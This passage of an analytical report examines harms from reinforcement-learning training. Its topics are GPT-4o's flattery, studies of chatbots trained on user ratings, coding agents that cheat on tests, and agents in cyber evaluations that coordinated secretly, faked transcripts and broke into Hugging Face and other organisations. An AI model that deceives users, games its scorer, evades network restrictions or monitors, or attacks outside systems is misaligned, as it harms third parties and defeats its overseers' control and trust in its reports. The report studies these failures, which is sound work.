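| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable, and late that night changes the model's standing instructions |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its fuller account |

OpenAI said the updated model not only flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Users posted examples online, including one in which it praised someone for giving up their medication.

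The update clearly meets the first two tests for a case, since OpenAI trained the model with RL and released it to a huge number of people. Whether the harm came from the reward is slightly less certain. In its first account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, it called its assessment early and said each of the changes may have played a part. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' thumbs ratings had probably made things worse. It published no experiment that removed only these ratings, and the rollback reversed all the changes at once. The link between the reward and the harm is therefore probable, and much better supported than any such link in the record of recommenders or pricing programs.

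OpenAI's managers share the blame because they overruled the testers' doubts. But even if they had launched just as hastily, they probably would have avoided the problem by keeping the old mixture of rewards.

### Training on users' approval

Five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had shown in simulation how badly this kind of reward can go wrong (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, and let it talk to users simulated by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to make answers with a thumbs-up more likely and answers with a thumbs-down less likely, until the ratings stopped improving.

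In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of travelling. In another, users described a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and gave good ratings to encouragement, so the chatbot learned to encourage them.

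A chatbot trained only with users who reward bad advice will predictably learn to give it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second experiment with a mix of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the chatbot learned to give it to them while still advising everyone else properly.

The chatbot learned to do this because treating users differently can earn more reward than treating them all alike. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 users, 980 give a thumbs-up only to sound advice and 20 only to encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 980 thumbs-up, and giving everyone encouragement earns 20. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and give each what it prefers earns all 1,000. The chatbot could identify the susceptible users from background information that described them as gullible or too dependent on it. It still learned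 to target them when the descriptions left this out, so it must have picked up on other differences.

The obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data, though it improved the chatbot's results on standard safety tests. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. When only 2% of users were susceptible, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original.

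Williams and colleagues chose four settings where they expected trouble, and they describe one as unrealistic. The users were language models told what to like. The experiment shows that training can produce a model that finds and exploits a small group of susceptible users if their ratings reward this. It doesn't show how many real users give such ratings.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might disempower users in ways they would regret. These were a small minority, but users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. On artificial prompts, even a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored disempowering answers higher than the alternatives.

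The clearest live experiment comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which answers from Meta's chatbot would get a "Love" reaction. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, varying only how much this prediction counted alongside helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
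|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The chatbot therefore learned to say goodbye, and the most heavily trained version sometimes did so turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. About 1 in 1,000 answers gets a heart, so the 28% rise amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers. The same change in weight added "bye" to about 2,000 answers per 100,000.

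This is reward hacking by a live system, and the evidence that the reward caused the behaviour is stronger than for GPT-4o. Real people used the RL-trained chatbot, and the behaviour became more common as the weight on hearts went up, with nothing else changed. The harm was trivial. Meta's researchers were testing whether users would leave more hearts, and they noticed the goodbyes when they compared the versions' answers by hand. They favour the lower weight, which produced no repeated goodbyes.

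### Evidence of harm to users

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eleven chatbot models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In every post used, the forum had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models' replies contradicted that verdict in 51% of cases.

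They then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, for eight rounds. Half of them got a sycophantic version, which endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. Afterwards, on 7-point scales, this group rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and rated its answers 9% higher. In the final version of the study, published in *Science* with a third experiment, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the models affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did.

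These experiments measured intentions straight after a conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot every other day ended up slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They didn't spend less time with other people, become less humble about their own opinions or feel less understood by others. An earlier four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), found that the type of chatbot people were assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use their chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people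 use chatbots more.

The average effects are real but modest, and mostly concern attitudes. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some ChatGPT users described its validation as accessible therapy, while others lost motivation when they realised that their confidence rested on flattery. The trials by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues are good evidence of how flattery affects people, but the researchers made the chatbots sycophantic on purpose, so the trials can't show that RLHF produced the flattery in commercial products.

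Average ratings could hide severe harm to a few people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With the roughly 800 million weekly users it reported at the time, that is about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These figures don't show what caused the distress, or how many people ChatGPT helped or harmed. But both groups are far smaller than the 2% in the simulation by Williams and colleagues, and the average rating in an A/B test would barely reflect how a model treated them.

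In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege GPT-4o encouraged his suicidal thoughts and the company designed it to foster psychological dependence. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he misused the product. Seven more lawsuits filed that November made similar allegations. Four of the lawsuits were about suicides, and the others were about delusions and breakdowns.

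Even if a court accepted all of this, it would not tie the harm to the April update, because Adam Raine died on 11 April, two weeks before the rollout. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on OpenAI's account, also notes that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while, though it considers the update to have made matters much worse. If GPT-4o was dangerously agreeable before the update, OpenAI's quick rollback returned people to a model with a milder form of the same fault. RLHF may have caused the earlier fault too, but no published experiment separates its effect from the effects of ordinary training text or of missing safeguards for people in crisis.

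### Newer models

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process after the rollback. In August 2025 it reported that in its own tests, its next main model, GPT-5, gave sycophantic answers to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to elicit them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

Demand for flattery is likely to persist. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. For mathematics and programming, developers can avoid the problem by using RL on tasks with checkable answers, because there is no rater to please. This doesn't work for advice about a quarrel with a friend, which can't be checked against a correct answer.

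Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and the eleven models that Cheng and colleagues tested. The flagship models of late 2026 are hard to compare because developers use different tests, and a model can pass a test of whether it corrects blatant errors but still endorse a user's one-sided story. They are probably less prone to crude flattery than GPT-4o was in April 2025.

### Bing and Grok

Two other chatbots drew news coverage for alarming behaviour, but both are weaker cases for the claim. Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group on 7 February 2023. Within days it insisted to one user that the year was 2022, threatened another who had published its instructions, and told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited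 each conversation to five questions.

Microsoft later confirmed that the chatbot ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4, but the two companies haven't published how they tuned the version in Bing that February, so the role of the reward is unknown, even though the effect on the public is confirmed. Raters seem unlikely to have rewarded threats. Perhaps the training covered only short exchanges and didn't shape the model's behaviour in long ones, which would be a gap in the training data rather than a reward that favoured the wrong behaviour.

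In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Adolf Hitler in replies to users on X. xAI apologised and blamed a change, active for 16 hours, to the code that fed instructions to the chatbot. The instructions told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Grok gave extremist replies to extremist posts. xAI removed the instructions and said the underlying language model was not involved.

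On that account, Grok's posts came from a bad instruction, like an editor ordering the news site to show only gambling stories, so they don't count as a case. But the account comes from a company with an interest in protecting its main product, and nobody outside the company has checked it. A model with different training might also have refused to follow the instruction to that extent.

OpenAI reduced much of GPT-4o's flattery on that Sunday night by changing its instructions, even though the fault lay in the training. The fact that new instructions stopped the posts is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the fault lay in the old instructions. The two incidents differ in what had changed just before each one. OpenAI had released a newly trained model, while xAI, if its account is accurate, had changed only the text given to an existing model.

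## Agents trained on tasks, 2025 and 2026: from faked test results to intrusions

Developers also use RL to train agents on tasks with checkable answers. Agents are AI systems that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. In 2025 some agents on the market cheated on the tests attached to their coding tasks. In July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on another company's servers.

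### How an automatic score rewards a shortcut

The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer supplies many tasks, each with a scorer. For coding tasks, the scorer is often a set of tests that run the finished program. The model makes many attempts at each task, earning a reward of 1 for an attempt that passes and 0 for one that fails. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.

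Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the tests check 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. The proper solution is a rule about dividing by 4, 100 and 400. A function that answers "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year also passes all four tests, although it gets 2028 wrong. An agent that can edit files can take the cruder route of changing the tests so that they always pass, which is the example used in Exame's *Quando a IA trapaceia* (2026). The scorer checks only the final result, so all three attempts receive a score of 1.

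How quickly the shortcut spreads depends on how much more often it works. In a simple version of the method, the model learns to imitate its own successful attempts. Each round of training then multiplies the odds of the shortcut by

$$\frac{\text{success rate of the shortcut}}{\text{success rate of honest attempts}}$$

If honest attempts succeed one time in ten and the shortcut always succeeds, the odds that an attempt uses the shortcut grow tenfold with each round of training. A shortcut that starts out in 1% of attempts reaches 9% after one round, 50% after two and 91% after three. On an easy task, where honest attempts succeed nine times in ten, it would reach only 1.4% after three rounds.

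When a training task is impossible, only cheating can earn a reward. Nobody includes such tasks on purpose, but OpenAI admits in its August 2026 technical report that broken tools and faulty settings make it difficult, at the scale of its training, to ensure that every problem can be solved as intended.

Better scorers help. Extra tests hidden from the model would catch the leap-year function, and a second model can read the attempt and look for cheating. But someone still has to decide what should count as cheating, because a clever shortcut is sometimes what the user wants.

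### Cheating in released models

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and reported in its system card, or safety report, that the model occasionally returned the expected test values instead of solving the general problem, and sometimes altered the tests. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during RL training. The behaviour meets all three criteria for a case because people were using the model for real work. The harm was mostly small. Users who noticed had to get the code rewritten, while others were left with programs that would fail later.

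METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one of them, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found and returned the answer the scorer had already calculated. On a larger set of general software tasks, METR caught it cheating in under 1% of attempts. The research tasks let o3 read the scoring code, which probably explains much of the difference. All ten times it was asked, o3 answered that behaviour like this went against the user's wishes, so ignorance of those wishes doesn't explain the cheating.

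NIST, the US standards agency, has collected similar findings from other testers. Scale AI caught models looking up the answers to test questions online. Their scores fell by about 15% when it blocked access to Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets, including many such tests. In another test, agents were given bugs to fix and found the later, corrected code in the project's records. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made impossible versions of common coding tests, which a model could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

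The rate of cheating depends heavily on the task. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, which summarizes a METR report of the same name, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives much lower rates for one serious kind of shortcut. In about 0.05% of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would shorten its task, and it succeeded in about 0.01%. Even at those rates, a million episodes would include about 500 attempts and 100 successes, and each success might earn a reward.

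### Training models to cheat on purpose

In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published an experiment on whether rewarding a model for faking test results also makes it worse in other ways. They gave a language model texts that described ways of cheating on coding tests. Then they trained it with RL on real tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were open to those cheats.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. Throughout training, they also tracked it on six tests of other kinds of misconduct, none of which the training had rewarded. Scores on all six began to worsen at about the point where cheats succeeded in more than 2% of attempts. When asked to help write software for detecting reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its written reasoning described hiding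 its real aims behind a harmless reply.

After ordinary RLHF on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating also prevented the wider misconduct, as did making the safety training more varied. The simplest remedy was to tell the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated in over 99% of attempts, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%.

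A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for forbidden cheating learns to disobey instructions as well as to cheat on tests. When cheating is allowed, the same reward no longer encourages disobedience. If this is right, developers contribute to the problem when they prohibit cheating that their scorer still rewards.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a similar experiment with cybersecurity tasks. Exame reports that a model trained on coding tasks with known loopholes later escaped a sealed-off area and tried to obtain login details in simulated security tests. The Romanian news site Financiarul reports that in one exercise the model attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

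In both experiments the researchers chose tasks with loopholes, and in the first they also told the model what the loopholes were. The results show what can happen when training rewards cheating, but not how often it happens. EleutherAI, a research group that works with freely available models, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of loophole and found it harder than expected to get models to learn to cheat through RL. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI suggests that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry a cheat over from one problem to the next. GPT-OSS models carried cheats over much more readily when the researchers trained them directly on examples of cheating. So whether one kind of cheating spreads to others may depend a good deal on the model.

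### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent has to use one specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string of characters called a flag. Under the instructions, agents could use only that flaw, and any other method would count as a failure.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment sealed off from the internet and from the other agents. It switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products to measure what the models could do without them. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use in its normal form. But about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never intended to release.

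The benchmark's makers, at the University of California, Berkeley, had expected models to look for shortcuts, and had seen them do so. Jingxuan He, one of the makers, told Bloomberg that earlier models had cheated only inside the sandbox (Doan and Anderson, in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*). Many of the tasks were also impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model.

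The fullest account of what the agents did is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices and found that agents with impossible tasks had discovered a way to leave messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files in five days. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to hundreds of others.

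On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details that someone had exposed on the internet, and posted them on the board. The next day, agents found a way into the company's servers. About 700 agents, more than 90% of those then active on the board, joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, and joined anyway because it might help the group to cheat.

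According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers (the programs that process users' datasets), gained administrator-level control of part of its systems and copied four private code repositories. They also took over a program that a customer of another company, Modal, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions.

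The lasting damage seems to have been limited, though an attacker who wanted to do harm could have done far more with the same access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets, and the company found its published software clean. The company still had to rebuild servers, replace credentials, hire outside investigators and report the intrusion to law enforcement.

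| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | During training, OpenAI's agents start leaving each other messages, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to agents working on ExploitGym. The on-call team advises that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the package service. OpenAI discovers that someone has taken administrator access, and makes repairs |
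| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and it informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did, through its own AI-based monitoring. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, safety filters blocked the material, so the staff ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on their own machines. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, still unaware of its part in the attack. The two companies made the connection three days later, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

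By then, the attack had been over for a week. Hugging Face shut out the last agents on 13 July, but most of the activity had ended early on the 12th, when a large group of agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running all at once. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably killed them. So it was partly luck that the attack didn't go on longer.

After the discovery, OpenAI blocked the test, cut the research systems' connections to the outside and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) points out that the company had passed up several earlier chances to step in. Financiarul, citing *Fortune*, reports that two employees had e-mailed managers months earlier to warn that OpenAI wasn't monitoring new models adequately during tests.

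### Three accounts of the motive

OpenAI first said the agents were trying to get the answers. It described them as "hyperfocused" on their scores, and Semafor's *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test* (2026) reported that they had correctly guessed that Hugging Face hosted the answer sheet. This explanation fits Hugging Face's later report, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that the only customer assets the agents reached in the breach were solutions to ExploitGym and an older test called CyberGym.

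Wijk and colleagues concluded instead, from the agents' messages and reasoning, that the agents searched Hugging Face mainly for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, so they hardly needed an answer sheet. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way.

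A third account, which Financiarul relays from *Fortune* and the *New York Times*, is that the agents attacked Hugging Face to hide that they had cheated. The transcripts partly support this. Agents that had already looked at a calculated flag expected to fail for it and searched for ways to remove the evidence. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small experiments. When agents mentioned in their reasoning whom they were trying to fool, they mentioned only the automatic scorer.

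The second account has the best evidence. The third describes largely the same plan, because an agent has to know what a scorer checks to get a dishonest flag past it. The search for answers probably mattered too, at least for some of the 700. In all three accounts, the aim was to pass without doing the task.

A weakness of this evidence is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise the text, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model. They used it because they had six days and far more text than people could read. Wijk and colleagues found many mistakes in the model's work and say they can't rule out deliberate deception, although they saw no sign of it.

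The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Hundreds of them attacked a real company to get round a check on their transcripts. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't read transcripts, so any agent could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flag.

### Why cheating looked worthwhile

Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the test's scoring. An agent that admitted it couldn't do the task received the same failing mark as one caught cheating. According to Financiarul, Knox thinks this was probably one of the reasons for the behaviour.

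The arithmetic is simple. Let a pass be worth 1 and a fail 0, and let $p$ be the chance that a cheat goes undetected. An agent that can't solve its task scores 0 if it says so and $p$ on average if it cheats, so cheating is better however small the chance. If being caught cost an extra $c$ points, cheating would pay only when

$$p > (1-p)\,c$$

A penalty of just over 0.11 would be enough to make honesty the better choice if the scorer caught nine cheats in ten, but it would have to be more than 9 if the scorer caught only one in ten. A penalty therefore can't replace accurate detection, and it would also fall on honest agents wrongly flagged as cheating.

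OpenAI's scorer didn't check for cheating, so Knox's point applies to the rules as the agents understood them. The July runs were evaluations, which measure a model without changing it, so the agents can't have learned anything from their scores. If Knox's explanation is right, the models must already have tended to pursue a passing score by any means, most likely because of earlier training with similar rewards.

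Before OpenAI's full report came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the company's first timeline began with a training run in May, and thought this might explain what went wrong.

### What training contributed

OpenAI reviewed millions of attempts by its models and found that training had rewarded the kinds of behaviour seen in July. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received the reward. In another, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website had no setting for it. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded.

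Over the training runs that produced the research model, agents cheated more often and more often tried to probe systems outside the task. The share of attempts in which agents sent each other unauthorised messages stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as passing on data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. Doyhenard (2026) argues in *Learning to Cheat* that reward hacking explains the intrusion better than any individual security hole does.

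Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own task. This doesn't fit a simple account in which each agent tries to raise its own score. Many of these agents had little to lose because they had already seen a calculated flag or were running out of time, and "recruiters" on the board looked for agents in that position. According to OpenAI, it had trained its models to work in teams when they had an official tool for it, and the habit spread to situations where they had no such tool.

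The test set-up also contributed. Impossible tasks made up 22% of the benchmark by OpenAI's count, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an impossible task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents that ran longer were also more likely to join in. EHO Musings, a personal blog, says that even a daily summary of the agents' work would easily have revealed the cheating.

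When OpenAI gave its models the standing instructions and software from its products, their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold in early experiments. That is encouraging for customers, but it doesn't show that the training was sound, because new instructions can suppress a fault that training produced, as with GPT-4o's flattery.

The instructions prohibited what the agents did. The agents pursued the part of the task that they expected to count towards their score and broke the rest of the instructions, whereas xAI says Grok carried out a bad order. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the system hadn't gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He is right that nothing suggests malice, but his account omits the prohibition.

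The incident passes the first two tests for a case, because RL trained the models and the harm reached outside companies, even though the agents were being tested. The answer to the third test is *probable*. OpenAI confirms that training rewarded similar behaviour and that the behaviour grew as training went on, which is stronger evidence than we have for GPT-4o. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison with a model trained without those rewards, and only OpenAI had the data. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. METR had already called for independent investigators to examine this, including whether such behaviour can be traced to particular RL runs (The Decoder).

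The safety filters were off during the test, which is a good reason not to count the intrusion as a failure of ChatGPT. Their absence matters less for the link between reward and behaviour, because the filters only block what a model has already learned to attempt.

### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber evaluations, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model were responsible, and that Mythos 5 had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July and notified the organisations on 27 July.

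These agents were also under test, but they didn't have to break out, because Anthropic had failed to block the test machines' internet access. The agents' instructions also didn't match their actual environment. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore presented the breaches as failures of operation and set-up. The models believed, or at least reasoned as if, they were attacking a simulation. SecurityBrief reports that Anthropic found no evidence of a deliberate attempt to escape.

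A faulty set-up doesn't explain everything, because the models behaved differently in it. The research model examined the system it had broken into, concluded that it was real and had nothing to do with the test, and stopped. Another assumed it was still in a simulation and kept going. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its checks before release had given no warning of "misalignment of this severity". It could not find a single root cause, but it found that its newer models show less of what it calls biased reasoning, which presumably includes explaining away signs that a target is real. It thinks changes to RL and safety training caused the decrease.

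If that is right, training affects how readily a model ignores such signs, and better training can reduce the problem. But it is still unknown whether a reward produced the behaviour. A person who is told that an exercise is simulated might also carry on too long, even with no reward for cheating. The breaches are much weaker evidence for the claim than the Hugging Face intrusion.

Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, Reuters reported. According to Financiarul, *Fortune* counts more than a hundred cases in which agents from leading laboratories left the environments meant to confine them and attacked outside organisations, including US government websites. The count suggests how common the problem has become, but not how many of the acts came from training, because a poorly sealed sandbox can lead to the same kind of incident as a badly trained model.

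### Pauses and a shelved model

Both companies slowed down parts of their work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a several-week pause in its higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models, during which it built a new monitor for them. Anthropic took care not to train against the monitor in a way that would teach models to evade it. Systems can also learn to evade the detectors that Byrd used against spoofing and that Shapira and colleagues proposed against flattery. Agents add a further difficulty because they can look for ways around a detector while they work.

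OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused RL training for two weeks on models meant for release, and it held back its largest planned RL run until 28 August. Despite new safeguards, an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions again on 20 September and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, the Press Trust of India reported, later said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The agent in the September run was not in public use, and there is no public evidence on whether it acted this way because training had rewarded similar shortcuts.

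At the end of September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Because the model was never released, this doesn't count as a failure of a deployed system. OpenAI had released GPT-4o's flattering update despite its testers' doubts, but this time it acted on a warning before release.

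These pauses were voluntary, and the pressure against them is strong. According to Financiarul, *Fortune* cites an analysis that found a model typically offers the best performance for its price for only a few months. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, told the magazine that the growing scale of RL has made it harder to check every training task for unintended solutions. Physically disconnecting the test computers from the internet would contain the agents better, but he expects it to be expensive because staff would practically have to work inside the data centres. It also wouldn't change what the training rewards, and customers' agents would still need the internet to do their jobs.

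## How often failures occurred and how fast they were found

Only a few of the cases so far have enough dates to show how quickly problems appeared. This table grades the main cases on the three tests and gives any published timing. A "fix" includes switching the system off.

| System | RL trained it | It affected the public | The reward caused harm | Release to first harm | First harm to discovery | Discovery to fix | Who noticed |
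|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight business systems, 2015–2025 | Confirmed | Confirmed | No serious harm known | – | – | – | – |
| German petrol stations, 2017 | Unknown | Probable | Unknown | About a year | About two years | Unknown | Economists |
| YouTube recommender, 2018 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Journalists and researchers suspected harm |
| Facebook feed ranking, 2018 | Unknown | Confirmed | Probable | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown (partial fix in 2020) | Facebook's researchers, political parties |
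| Bing chatbot, 2023 | Unknown | Confirmed | Unknown | Days | Days | Days | Users and a reporter |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed | Unknown | Known before release | Unknown | Anthropic |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Probable | Three days at most | Three days at most | Two days | Users (testers had doubts earlier) |
| Meta's test chatbot, 2025 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Confirmed, but trivial | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Meta's researchers |
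| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Probable | In testing | Two days at most for Hugging Face, eight or nine for OpenAI | Five days for OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic's agents, 2026 | Confirmed | Confirmed | Unknown | In testing | Up to about three months | Unknown | Anthropic |

Four systems score at least "probable" on all three tests: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the GPT-4o update, Meta's test chatbot and OpenAI's agents. All four are language models from 2025 or 2026, and two of them caused little harm. This pattern arises partly because chatbot makers disclose more than other firms. The petrol stations' software can't pass the first test, no matter how much it raised prices.

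### Soon after release, or soon noticed

People who say that RL systems go wrong quickly may mean that harm starts soon after release, or that someone notices it soon after it starts. Both were true of the April GPT-4o update. OpenAI released a fixed policy, so the flattery was there from the first conversations, and users could see it in their own chats. But the table leaves out earlier versions, whose milder flattery had been reinforcing some people's delusions for an unknown length of time.

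Where two neighbouring petrol stations had both adopted the software, margins began to rise about a year later, and economists reported the rise roughly two years after that. Customers were unlikely to notice an extra two cents a litre because they couldn't see what the price would have been without the software.

Researchers don't even agree on whether recommendation feeds cause harm. YouTube has used RL since about 2018, and they still can't say whether that changed anyone's politics. Outsiders find it hard to distinguish a recommender that slowly harms people from a harmless one.

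Detection also looks faster than it is because the record leaves out failures that no one has found yet. Suppose people discover half of all failures within a month and the other half only after six years. Three years after release, every failure on record will have been found within a month. The four systems that pass the tests are all less than two years old, so they may have failures that will take longer to find.

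Sometimes it isn't clear when a failure was discovered. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, says that OpenAI's agents misused an internal software system for over two months before a crash in early July revealed it, but one of OpenAI's teams had already noticed the agents' messages in May. If that team could have stopped the run, detection was quick and the delay was in acting; otherwise, detection took about two months.

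### What a run of successes can prove

Companies have more reason to publish their successes than their failures. Suppose 100 firms each deploy an RL system and half of the systems fail. If firms publish 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, readers see 45 successes and 5 failures. The failure rate among published cases is then 10%, while the actual rate is 50%.

Companies published accounts of several failures in the table, but often the public already knew or the harm was trivial. Users had posted examples of GPT-4o's flattery, and Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. In a harmless case that Rogero describes, OpenAI explained in April 2026 that a reward model used to train ChatGPT to have a "nerdy" personality had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Several versions of ChatGPT learned to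 mention them. Anthropic's three breaches are an exception, because the company found them in its own records and, as far as is known, nobody had accused it of anything.

None of the eight business systems is known to have done serious harm. To see how much a clean record can prove at best, imagine that someone picks 12 deployments at random and finds that none of them failed. If each had the same independent chance $p$ of failing, the chance of such a clean record is

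$$(1-p)^{12}$$

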